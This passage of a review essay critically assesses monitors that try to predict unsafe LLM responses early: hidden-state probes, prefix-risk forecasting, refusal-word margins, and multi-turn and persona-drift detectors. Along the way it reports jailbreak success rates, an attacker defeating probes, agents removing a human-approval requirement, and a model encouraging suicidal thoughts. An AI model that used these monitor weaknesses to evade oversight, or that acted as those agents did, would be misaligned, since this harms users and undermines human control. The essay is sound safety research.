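The correlation of 0.94 rests on only six points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.99. Part of the correlation also comes from the way the probe is fitted. A probe fitted to successes and failures makes fewer errors if it scores states with many successes higher, so fitting raises those scores even though nobody gave the probe the states' success rates.

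A harder test used 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as one for a philosophy tutor. A probe trained on the personality prompts had an AUROC of 0.890 on these, and the correlation with success rates fell to 0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variation between prompts. The system prompts were new, but the requests seem to have been the same 50. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly reflect the style of the prompts it was trained on. A convincing test would hold out whole requests and whole system prompts together.

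Even the weaker result is evidence that hidden states contain information about compliance beyond the harmfulness of the request. Its practical value is less clear. An operator choosing between two system prompts could compare their average positions without generating any text, but generating full answers to the same 50 requests would take a few minutes and measure the success rates directly.

### One token later

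*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a whole response will be harmful from its first token. A single token such as "I" or "Sure" contains no harmful content, so this still counts as early warning, and the lead time covers almost all of the text before any harmful content appears.

Their method first trains a simple classifier on each layer, with a penalty that drives most of its weights towards zero. It keeps the numbers with the largest remaining weights, groups those that rise and fall together across the training prompts, and averages each group. A small neural network then makes the prediction from these averages. In one test, selecting and grouping reduced 92,160 numbers per response to 648. This improved the F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, from 73.5 to 78.5 out of 100, presumably because the classifier had less irrelevant detail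 to fit.

The labels describe complete responses, and the method beat nearly all its competitors on five test sets and two models. Among them were large language models that read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response. But some of the test sets contained very few failures. The published accuracy and F1 scores for Qwen3 8B make it possible to work back to the counts, assuming that a comparison classifier that caught nothing also raised no false alarms:

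| Test set | Responses | Harmful | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S-Eval | 177 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| WildJailbreak | 109 | 21 | 12 | 10 |

The method scored highest on HarmEval, which contained one harmful response. Over the three sets, it caught 19 of 38 harmful responses and raised false alarms on 14 of 342 harmless ones, a rate of about 4%. A single token therefore gives the method real predictive power, but far from enough to rely on alone.

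Performance fell when the test prompts came from a different set than the training prompts. When both came from the same set, F1 scores were 64 to 79 for Llama 3.1 8B and 72 to 83 for Qwen3 8B. After training on one set, average scores on the other four were 42 to 59 for Llama and 59 to 72 for Qwen. The test data were also easier than real traffic in one respect, because Wang and colleagues kept only responses on which three judges agreed. This removes many of the borderline answers that intermediate-risk prompts produce.

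The first token of an answer could plausibly help predict whether the answer will be unsafe, because the model samples that token at random and the prompt doesn't fully determine it. Wang and colleagues conclude that it does help, since their classifier was less accurate when applied to the hidden state before that token. However, they had trained the classifier on the later state and did not retrain it on the earlier one, which put prediction from the prompt alone at a disadvantage.

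They also tested whether changing the hidden state would change the response. Shifting it away from the direction the classifier associated with harm lowered the share of harmful responses from 79% to 70%, but shifting it in a random direction lowered the share to 74%. About half of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the hidden state in any direction.

### When the benign prompts get harder

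Probes need training data. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, look for a sign of harmful requests that needs almost none. They take the hidden state at each token of the prompt from an intermediate layer, and feed it straight into the final step that normally produces next-token probabilities. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, gives a rough prediction of the next token at that depth. They then compute its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is:

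H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. H is 0 if one token has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads out.

The trend in entropy across a prompt is a better predictor of whether the prompt is harmful than the average entropy, which predicts little. Kendall's τ measures this trend by comparing entropy at every pair of positions in the prompt. It is the share of pairs in which entropy rises from the earlier position to the later one, minus the share in which it falls, so it is 1 if entropy rises throughout and −1 if it falls throughout. On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and to rise in Gemma 7B. The signal was strongest in the intermediate layers and weaker at the last layer.

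The ordinary benign prompts in these tests came from a collection of everyday chats and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Nikolenko and colleagues also used a harder set, the benign prompts of JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style. The entropy trend separated harmful requests from these prompts less well than from the ordinary ones.

For each model, the method treats one direction of entropy change as a sign of harm, so a harmless prompt whose entropy moves the same way gets a high score. The trend may reflect how a prompt is written as well as what it asks for, which could explain the weaker separation. Nikolenko and colleagues present the signal as a diagnostic finding, not a finished detector.

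The study also measured only recognition and did not check whether any prompt led to a harmful response. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, without the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so the signal can hardly indicate whether a refusal is coming.

Prompt-labelled probes can also do worse on unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues' probes, trained on sexual content, averaged an AUROC of about 0.72 on a mixed collection of tweets and other harmful text, although their accuracy was mostly above 90% on three datasets closer to the training data. Probes did even worse under deliberate attack. An automated attacker with full access to the model and the probe defeated a single-layer probe every time, after 13 steps on average. When the probe combined several layers, the attacker succeeded at most 58% of the time.

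Signals that help cause a behaviour may predict it more reliably when the test data differ from the training data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* found that, under these conditions, the most reliable features for predicting correct answers were those with a distinct causal role in the model's behaviour. The paper tested tasks such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts, so whether this extends to harmful compliance is an open question.

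### Prompts on which the model wavers

Intermediate-risk prompts limit how well any probe can predict compliance. At ordinary temperatures, the prompt fixes only the probability of compliance, and random sampling determines whether a given response complies. Suppose a model complies 20% of the time with half of the prompts and 80% of the time with the other half. A probe that perfectly separated the two halves would still have an AUROC of only 0.80 for predicting individual responses, because one response in five differs from the more likely outcome for its prompt. If the model complied half the time with every prompt, no probe could do better than chance.

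High scores are therefore easiest to get when most cases are clear, or at temperature 0, which Park and colleagues used. For intermediate prompts, it is fairer to test how well a probe predicts the failure rate over many samples. A probe that gave 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second would be predicting as well as possible, whatever its AUROC.

Models' forecasts of their own refusals have a similar weakness. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent them the request in a new chat. The forecasts were good overall, roughly equivalent to an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, but substantially worse for requests near the boundary between refusing and answering, where a warning would be most useful.

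Probes can also be trained to estimate how much a model's answers vary. Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, grouped a model's responses by meaning, computed a safety-weighted measure of how spread out they were, and trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to estimate it from the prompt alone. A monitor could then estimate instability without sampling twenty answers. But entropy, like Larsen's stability index, adds no information beyond the failure rate when the only outcomes are refusal and full compliance. Such a probe could give extra warning only if it also detected partial answers and those predicted full failure.

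## Do unsafe answers give signs while they are being written?

Monitors can often detect within a few tokens that a response will turn out unsafe, but it is much less clear that they do so before the harmful part begins. None of the studies of harmful answers discussed here marked the first harmful token and compared the timing of the alarm with it, as De Negri and colleagues did for repetition loops. Most show only that the alarm came before the end of the response.

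### The risk of a half-written answer

A prefix is the part of a response that the model has written so far. Its risk is the share of possible continuations that turn out unsafe, with each continuation weighted by its probability. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, define it as:

risk at token k = P(full response is unsafe | prompt and first k tokens)

Suppose the chatbot in the email example has written "Accounts like this one". Software saves the prefix and has the model complete it 16 times, the number ProbGuard uses. Four of the completions give instructions for taking over the account, so the estimated risk is 25%. The model then adds "are easiest to get into when", and 12 of 16 new completions give instructions, which raises the estimate to 75%. An alarm at this point would be an early warning, because the text still contains nothing a stranger could use.

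Sixteen completions give only a rough estimate of risk. If the true risk is 25%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. If all 16 completions are harmless, the risk could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). Huang and colleagues compared estimates from 16 completions with estimates from 128 and found that the two typically differed by 7 percentage points.

Before a model writes its first token, the risk of a harmful answer is the prompt's failure rate. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) splits that rate by first token and uses the term "branch risk" for the risk that follows each one. Suppose a model starts 10% of its answers with "Sure" and the other 90% with "I", and that 90% of the "Sure" answers and 5% of the "I" answers are harmful. The prompt's failure rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%. A monitor that has seen the first token can therefore make a much better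 forecast than one that has seen only the prompt. If both openings led to harm equally often, the first token would not improve the forecast.

A high risk does not by itself mean that a warning is early. Once a response contains harmful instructions, nearly every continuation counts as unsafe, so the risk is close to 100%.

### Learning to predict the risk

Completing every prefix 16 times would be too slow in a live product, so Huang and colleagues trained a second model, ProbGuard, to predict the share of completions that would be unsafe. For training data, they had Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B begin answers to harmful prompts, stopped them after 5 to 15 tokens, and sampled 16 completions of up to 512 tokens from each prefix. A judge model labelled which completions were unsafe.

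ProbGuard receives the prompt and, instead of the words the model chose, the 50 most likely candidates at each position in the answer, with their probabilities. It can therefore distinguish a model that was almost certain to write "Sure" from one that nearly wrote "Sorry".

In one test, ten tokens into Qwen3 8B's answers, ProbGuard's forecasts of the sampled risk had a root-mean-square error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 34 for the best existing monitor. However, that monitor had been trained to judge text, not to forecast the share of continuations that would be unsafe. When Huang and colleagues trained a version of ProbGuard on the same targets but gave it only the chosen tokens, its error was about 13 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on prefix risk, and little came from adding token probabilities to the input.

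ProbGuard's squared error fell only slightly as the response grew, from 0.0174 after five tokens to 0.0157 after 20. Perhaps the first few tokens usually determine whether an answer will be unsafe. Or perhaps ProbGuard relies mostly on the prompt and could have made much the same forecast before the model wrote anything. Testing a version that read only the prompt would distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues compared only different ways of representing the prefix.

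Labelling errors also limit how well ProbGuard can measure small risks. In a test, the judge wrongly marked 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe. If such errors are independent, a set of 16 safe completions will include at least one false "unsafe" label about 62% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard as a defence by running six kinds of jailbreak on 200 harmful requests to Qwen3 8B. Without a monitor, 550 of the 1,200 attacks succeeded. With ProbGuard checking the first ten tokens, 9 succeeded, compared with 29 for Llama Guard 3, the best of the other monitors. But every request in this test was harmful, and Huang and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for harmless requests. Without that rate, the result is hard to interpret, as with Ashok and May's warning system.

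Many of ProbGuard's alarms were probably early, since ten tokens are often only an opening phrase. But the test did not mark where each response became unsafe, so it shows only that the alarms came well before the end of the response.

### Compliance words against refusal words

A simpler signal needs no training at all. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a different group from the one that tested personality prompts, call their method Temporal Logit Observability. It uses two fixed word lists, one typical of compliance ("Sure", "Here's", "Step 1") and one typical of refusal ("Sorry", "I cannot", "illegal"). At each position it takes the model's raw scores for the next token, averages the ten highest in each list, and subtracts:

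margin = average compliance score − average refusal score

A positive margin means that compliance words are ahead. The researchers tracked this margin in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under three kinds of attack, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. Of the 720 attacks, 285 succeeded.

The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.77. The position at which refusal words first took the lead did about as well, at 0.78. These figures pool all 12 model-attack combinations, so they partly reflect differences between models and attacks. Within a single combination, the five-token margin had an average AUROC of 0.72, and it was close to chance for Qwen under two of the three attacks. The margin before the first token already averaged 0.71, so by this measure, watching the model write five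 tokens added almost nothing.

The researchers turned the signal into an early-stop rule. If refusal words have not taken the lead at any of the first five tokens, software halts the response and substitutes a standard refusal. This cut the overall success rate by two-thirds, but the effect depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Success without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Story template around the request | 57.9% | 3.3% |
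| Optimised string added to the request | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Request after three preparatory turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| All | 39.6% | 13.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks. In each, refusal words must have led at some point in the first five tokens, but the model still complied.

The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless questions. Since it halts any response in which refusal words fail to take the lead, refusal words must have led on these questions too, even though a model has no reason to refuse them. This may be because the method splits its phrases into single tokens, which makes the "I" in "I cannot" count as a refusal word. Whatever the cause, the margin reflects more than whether the model is about to refuse.

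The rule wrongly halted 46.0% of harmless requests that had the same wrapping as the attacks. A stricter version, which also requires a low margin before the first token, halted 12.6% of them, but it lowered the attacks' success rate only to about 22.5%. On Mistral, the stricter version still halted 44.4% of the wrapped harmless requests. The rule therefore responds partly to the form of a request, which a monitor could examine before the model writes anything.

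Park and colleagues did not mark where harmful content began, so strictly their test shows only that the signal precedes the outcome of the whole response. Still, stopping a response after five tokens leaves little room for harm. The outcome itself can also be uncertain. In their human check, two reviewers classed 108 of 240 responses as ambiguous or partial, though these responses were chosen partly because automatic judges disagreed about them.

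### What counts as on time?

StreamGuard, the monitor built by Kavumba and colleagues, also learns from 16 continuations of each prefix, but takes four from each of four different models. It therefore estimates how models in general might continue the text, not how the monitored model would. This makes StreamGuard easier to use with many models, but its alarms depend partly on which models wrote the continuations. When Llama 3 8B wrote all of them, StreamGuard raised an alarm on time for 93.8% of a set of unsafe responses, compared with 85.9% when Qwen 2.5 7B wrote them all.

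With the usual mixture, the largest version of StreamGuard had these results on 813 unsafe responses:

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard also flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless responses whose wording resembled unsafe requests, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%.

"On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, even if harmful words have already appeared. Kavumba and colleagues chose this point because the test data label whole sentences as unsafe, not individual tokens, and unsafe sentences often start with harmless words.

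This definition is so lenient that Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learns to detect the point at which text has already become unsafe, was on time in almost nine cases out of ten. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence of forecasting, and StreamGuard's lead of 2.7 points could come from better forecasts or from better detection.

There was also little opportunity for early warning, because the first sentence of the answer was already unsafe in 91% of the responses. In those cases, an early alarm would have to come before the model had written anything.

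Kavumba and colleagues made the alarms earlier by training StreamGuard on the score of the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average score. On-time alarms rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on the harmless responses rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. A single harmful continuation is then enough to give a prefix a high score, so the monitor treats many probably harmless answers as dangerous.

Response length is an even weaker basis for judging whether an alarm is early. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that raised 86.3% of its alarms on unsafe responses within the first tenth of the text. In a 300-token response, an alarm at token 30 would be 90 tokens early if the harm started at token 120, but 25 tokens late if it started at token 5. The figure also leaves out every unsafe response that the monitor missed.

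### Alarms caused by the prompt and by the answer

An alarm raised during a response may mostly reflect the risk from the prompt. If the prompt already made failure likely, a monitor could have raised the same alarm before the first token. Monitoring the response adds information only when the risk changes as the model writes.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, come closest to training a monitor on this change, using models that take images as well as text. They cut unsafe responses off just before the first clearly risky token and train a small classifier to recognise the model's hidden state at that point. They use the prompt and earlier points in the response as examples of ordinary states. When the classifier's score passes 0.8, the system switches on extra weights that steer the model towards a safe answer for at least the next eight tokens.

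To check that the classifier was not reacting only to dangerous prompts, Ma and colleagues gave it two openings of a response to the same prompt, a safe one that refused or redirected the request and an unsafe one that showed willingness to help. It flagged 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings it flagged were unsafe. Since there were equal numbers of each, these figures imply that it also flagged about 12% of the safe openings.

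This is good evidence that the signal depends on the answer as well as the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the signal gives early warning, because the model had already agreed to comply and the test used the highest score at any token in the opening.

The researchers also sorted the first alarm in each response by its cause:

- **Prompt-induced:** the user's request was clearly harmful.
- **Drift:** the text just before the alarm had started to become unsafe.
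- **Self-generated drift:** the request was not clearly unsafe, but the model introduced harmful content.
- **False:** the text around the alarm was harmless.

Most alarms were prompt-induced, which is unsurprising because the test sets consisted mainly of risky requests. For these alarms, the results do not show that the monitor gained any information by waiting for the answer. The drift alarms did require watching the answer, but by definition they came after the text had started to become unsafe, so they look more like quick detections of unsafe text than warnings of it.

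Between 3.87% and 7.95% of alarms were false, depending on the model and test set. Because these percentages are shares of alarms, not of safe responses, they would be much higher in traffic with fewer dangerous requests. For example, if the monitor flagged 92% of unsafe responses and 12% of safe ones, and 4% of responses were unsafe, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Ordinary requests might cause fewer false alarms than the test prompts, many of which look dangerous but are harmless.

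SafeRI's training data mark where harm begins, but its evaluation does not report how far its alarms are from that point. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that harm may emerge gradually, with no single first token. By the time the classifier scores a hidden state, the model has already computed the probabilities for the next token, and the correction affects only the token after that, so an alarm exactly at the onset would let the first risky token through.

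### Instability in the next-token probabilities

The monitors above estimate risk or look for signs of compliance. Instability within a response is another possible signal, but the best evidence on it comes from research on wrong answers rather than harmful ones. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether abrupt changes in a model's next-token probabilities predict mistakes in reasoning.

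At each token they add two quantities:

instability = D + H

H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current probabilities and those at the previous token. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have no likely tokens in common. If the probabilities of two words change from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, D is 0.37 and H is 0.33, so D + H is about 0.69. A response's instability score is the highest value of D + H at any token.

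On 1,319 school maths problems, this score predicted wrong answers from six small open models with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.71. Long responses have more chances to produce a high peak, so Chen and colleagues also used only the first 50 tokens. The AUROCs fell to between 0.57 and 0.65, which suggests there is only a weak signal early in the response.

"Instability" may also be too strong a word for what the score measures. On 300 of the problems, the combined score for one Llama model had an AUROC of 0.657. Entropy alone reached 0.650, while the change between tokens alone reached 0.511, barely better than chance. The likely next word changes at every position even in a fluent sentence, so a large change need not signal trouble. Shuffling the order of the probabilities before computing the score only lowered the AUROC to 0.652. Most of the score's predictive power therefore came from how uncertain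 the model was at its most uncertain point.

The timing of that point may matter more. In 100 responses from the same model, those that peaked early were more often right:

| Position of the peak | Responses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

Chen and colleagues interpret early instability as a chance to correct course, and late instability as a breakdown with too little text left to recover. But only 2 of the 14 answers in the late group were right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 43%. The pattern persisted when the researchers looked for the peak only within the first 50 tokens. Accuracy was 54% for peaks in the first quarter of that window and 28% for peaks in its second half. Harder problems could also produce both later uncertainty and more mistakes, without one causing the other.

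On a set of logic questions, the relationship reversed. The model got only 8 of 300 right, and those 8 tended to have higher instability than the wrong answers, so instability predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.05. Most of its errors were confident. A jailbroken model that complies without hesitation could look just as stable, and an alarm based on instability would miss it.

Chen and colleagues compared instability only with the final answer and did not mark the first mistake in the reasoning, so their results do not show whether the peak came before or after that mistake. A live monitor also could not identify the highest peak, or determine whether it came early or late in the response, until the model had finished writing. The version limited to the first 50 tokens avoids this problem, but its predictions are weaker.

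## Do conversations become unstable before they turn unsafe?

Some monitors can flag a multi-turn jailbreak about one turn before it succeeds. The evidence that conversations become unstable before they turn unsafe is much weaker. Studies that looked for this instability found effects that were small, appeared only just before the failure, or could be explained by earlier failures.

### A warning one turn ahead

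Suppose the user who wants to get into a former partner's email account first asks how account recovery works, then which security questions are most common, and then how people usually answer them. A monitor that judges each message separately may find nothing wrong, although the direction is clear. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built a monitor that follows the course of the conversation. It runs after each user message and before the model's reply:

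1. It takes the model's hidden state and compresses it to 69 numbers meant to capture what matters for safety.
2. A small classifier converts these numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. The monitor adds up the risk over the turns so far and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold.
4. If the total is high but still below the threshold, the monitor simulates the next three turns 16 times, eight with user messages drawn from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. It raises an alarm if the attacks would push the total up much further than the harmless messages would.

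The running total is a CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard way to detect a change in a noisy series:

G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + L(t) − k)

L(t) is the risk score at turn t, expressed as log-odds, and k is the average score in harmless conversations. Suppose L exceeds k by 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 on four successive turns. The running total of these differences rises to 0.5, 1.7, 3.2 and 5.2, so a threshold of 5 triggers an alarm on the fourth turn, even though no single turn adds more than 2. In a harmless conversation, scores below k bring the total back towards zero.

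Yan and colleagues had three classifiers label each reply, and counted the model as complying at the first reply that at least two of them flagged as harmful. The lead is the number of turns from the first alarm to that reply. All the tests used Qwen 2.5 7B. The closest competitor was TARS, a version of the model with extra training to resist attacks. Its refusals counted as alarms.

| Test set | SafeDream's average lead | False alarms | TARS's average lead | False alarms |
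|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 turns | 7.9% | 0.38 turns | 5.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 turns | 6.6% | 0.55 turns | 5.7% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 turns | 8.0% | 0.31 turns | 4.2% |

Five classifiers that judge each turn on its own were late on average on all three test sets. The comparison with TARS is less informative, because a model that resists attacks would not be expected to refuse while the messages are still harmless. SafeDream runs before the model replies, so even a lead of zero would be enough to prevent the harm.

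How early SafeDream gives warning depends heavily on how the start of failure is defined. If a flag from one classifier is enough to count a reply as harmful, the average alarm on XGuard-Train comes 1.53 turns after the model complies, instead of 1.11 turns before. This definition moves the onset 2.64 turns earlier, in conversations that last about five turns. Replies that only one classifier flags are probably a mix of labelling errors and partial compliance. If most are partial compliance, SafeDream often raises its alarm after the model has started giving some harmful help, and a simpler monitor that looked for partial answers might do just as well.

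The order of turns seems to matter. When Yan and colleagues shuffled them, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.63, although part of that drop may be because shuffled conversations are unlike anything in the training data. Removing the simulated futures cut the warning lead to 0.53 turns and slightly increased false alarms.

SafeDream could have achieved these results by recognising attacks in progress, so they do not show that it can predict whether an attack will succeed. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks but without any attempt to extract harmful content, and a monitor could tell the two apart by that difference alone. To test prediction, researchers would need to compare successful attacks with failed ones.

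Recognising attacks early is still useful, but false alarms would be a problem in ordinary traffic. SafeDream detected 88.7% of the attacks in XGuard-Train, but if one conversation in 100 were an attack, only about 10% of SafeDream's alarms would be for real attacks.

### Gradual and sudden change

SafeDream relies on risk building up over several turns. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both gradual and sudden changes, using 157 chains of requests in a simulated office. In one chain, the user asks for a summary of a policy on releasing AI models, requests a legitimate change to a testing threshold, complains that a release is behind schedule, and finally asks the agent to weaken or remove the requirement for human approval. The agent fails if it leaves the file in the unsafe state, whatever it says in its reply.

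Nine models failed in 44.4% of cases overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. Gradual escalation worked most consistently across models. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, failed in 72% of the "slow-boil" chains, compared with 23.1% of all cases. Sudden pivots worked less well on some models. Seed 2.0 Lite failed in 50% of the chains that used them, compared with 87.2% of all cases.

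The comparison does not isolate the effect of pace, because the benchmark does not pair each gradual chain with a sudden version of the same request. Each model also ran each chain only once.

Conversations that turn unsafe suddenly give little warning. If a user asks for four ordinary edits and then for the removal of an approval step, the first four turns may be identical to those of a harmless conversation, so no monitor could tell the two apart. In that case, the dangerous request is the first evidence of risk, and a monitor can intervene only between that request and the agent's action. Similarly, in Rodríguez Salgado's test, adding one sentence took some models from no unsafe choices to almost all unsafe choices.

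Gradual chains offer more to measure, but Bisconti and colleagues did not test any warning signal on them. They found that the models that failed least often tended to use their tools less after the first dangerous request. This drop in tool use is a reaction to the request, so it can't give advance warning of it.

### Drift from the model's usual character

A model's character might also change gradually before the model does harm. Developers train models to act as a helpful assistant, but a model can also play other characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters as they played 275 characters. They subtracted the average hidden state for these characters from the average for the ordinary assistant, which gave a direction in the model's hidden states. A reply's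 position along this direction measures how close the model is to its usual character.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted slowly and ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

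Lu and colleagues then tested whether distance from the assistant precedes harmful replies. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the characters with unrelated questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the model's position in its first reply and the share of harmful second replies was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model.

This signal comes before the failure, but position explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation. Distance from the assistant also doesn't identify which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing a demon gave more harmful replies. Models close to the assistant very rarely gave harmful replies, so the measure may be better at identifying safe conversations than at predicting harmful ones.

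The experiment also tested characters assigned by the system prompt, not gradual drift. The assigned character could explain both the model's position in the first reply and the harm in the second. Lu and colleagues do not report a lead time or a false-alarm rate.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the position of a model's reply depends mostly on the user's latest message, not on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A monitor therefore can't predict drift simply by extending the trend of the last few turns.

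Instability can be a misleading warning sign, because a model can also waver while recovering from failure. In one of their conversations, a jailbreak had Qwen 3 32B play a broker of inside information, and the model consistently gave unethical answers. After several ordinary how-to questions, it moved back towards the assistant persona and then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated samples.

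Lu and colleagues also capped how far the hidden states could move away from the assistant. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in two of the models, without reducing performance on capability tests. The hidden states' position therefore seems to influence harmful behaviour as well as correlate with it. A provider could apply such a cap all the time, without having to predict when a conversation will go wrong.

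### Slow recovery near a tipping point

Physicists and ecologists have a theory of how instability should build up before a collapse. A lake, for example, may absorb small disturbances for years and then change abruptly at a tipping point. According to the theory, a system close to such a point takes longer to recover from each disturbance. The simplest model of this is:

x(t + 1) = a × x(t) + noise

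Here x is the distance from the normal state, and a is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. After five steps, 3% of a disturbance remains if a is 0.5, and 59% remains if a is 0.9. When a reaches 1, disturbances no longer fade and the system is no longer stable.

Slow recovery makes the system more variable, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Let V be the variance of x and s² the variance of the noise. Multiplying x by a multiplies its variance by a², and independent noise adds s². Once the variance has settled at a constant value:

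V = a²V + s², so V = s² / (1 − a²)

The variance of x is 1.33 times the noise variance at a = 0.5 and 5.26 times at a = 0.9. The correlation between successive values of x equals a, so it rises too. A monitor could look for either change.

This theory can't predict every failure. A large enough shock, such as a sudden dangerous request, could push a system into failure while a is still low. Conditions can also change so fast that the system passes its tipping point before a trend is visible. Other failures are steady declines with no tipping point. False alarms are possible too, because variance also rises when noise increases, for instance when a user starts jumping between subjects.

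Variance is difficult to use as a warning sign in conversations. An estimate from five independent values has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance, so even a doubling would be hard to detect over a few turns. If a model always either refuses or complies fully, the variance of its decisions also adds no information beyond the failure rate, as with Larsen's stability index.

The choice of test cases can also make the theory look better than it is. In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings cautioned against testing warning signals only on systems known to have collapsed. They simulated systems that collapsed by chance and found that the usual signals gave too many false positives. A chance collapse typically involves a run of disturbances in the same direction, which can look like slow recovery. A fair test therefore needs conversations that stayed safe as well as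 ones that failed.

### Arguments between people

*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) applied the theory to human arguments and did include conversations that stayed civil. Its main data are 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack.

Litchiowong's model assumes that people are more willing to repair a misunderstanding if they expect the other person to try too. The chance q that someone attempts a repair changes from turn to turn:

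q(t + 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(αq(t) − κ)))

α is the benefit when both people attempt a repair, and β is how strongly people respond to benefits and costs. κ is the cost of trying, which grows as the two people attach different emotions to the same words. With α = 2 and β = 3, repair collapses suddenly when the cost passes 1.138, and recovers only when the cost falls below 0.862. The slope of the equation at the stable level of q plays the role of a in the simpler model. It is about 0.27 at a cost of 0.9, 0.65 at a cost of 1.1, and 1 at the tipping point.

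The data fit this account poorly. Variance should rise before an attack, but it fell on all three measures where its change differed significantly between attacks and civil conversations (differences in vocabulary, differences in emotional meaning, and attempts at repair). It also fell faster before attacks. Litchiowong suggests that variance peaks before the tipping point and then drops as the conversation settles into its new state. That is possible, but unless the theory specifies in advance when the peak should occur, this explanation could fit almost any pattern. One result did match the prediction: differences in vocabulary became more strongly correlated from one turn to the next.

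The signals closest to the theory also faded when Litchiowong measured them earlier. The table gives p-values for the difference in variance trends between the two kinds of conversation, where a low value means that chance is an unlikely explanation:

| Last turns left out before the attack | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional meaning | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.336 | 0.789 |
| Attempts at repair | 0.016 | 0.309 | 0.997 | 0.070 |
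| Toxicity | 0.444 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The result for emotional meaning one turn earlier is no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. For toxicity, by contrast, the difference is clearer two or three turns before the attack. But its variance was also unusually *low* in conversations heading for an attack, which Litchiowong calls a "calm before the storm".

A live monitor could not use the measure of emotional meaning, because the measure depends on everything each person says in the conversation, including later turns. Litchiowong also trained a classifier on the first 60% of each conversation. Its best AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.539 using toxicity alone, and adding the measure of emotional meaning lowered the score slightly. In a second set of 1,169 Reddit discussions, only one of four indicators was significant.

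### Persistent risk in conversations with GPT models

In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Failure in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala (2026) looks for unstable periods that precede mistakes in reasoning, rather than harmful replies, in conversations with GPT models. Pendyala uses observable features of each conversation to infer whether it is in a low-risk or high-risk state. These states tend to last for several turns, and in four held-out datasets, later failures were up to 2.76 times as likely in the high-risk state as in the low-risk one.

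An early-warning signal has to predict the first failure in a conversation, or predict later failures better than the earlier ones already do. A signal that stays high while failures continue does not necessarily do either. Suppose a user spends ten turns on a problem that is too hard for the model. Any measure related to difficulty will stay high, and the model will keep making mistakes. But after the first mistake, the errors so far already show that more are likely.

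Pendyala also reports that instability rises before failures within the same conversation. This is better evidence, because differences in difficulty between conversations can't explain it alone. The rise could still occur if questions get harder as a conversation goes on. If failures were rare, most alarms would be false even at a risk ratio of 2.76.

### A formula for the tipping point

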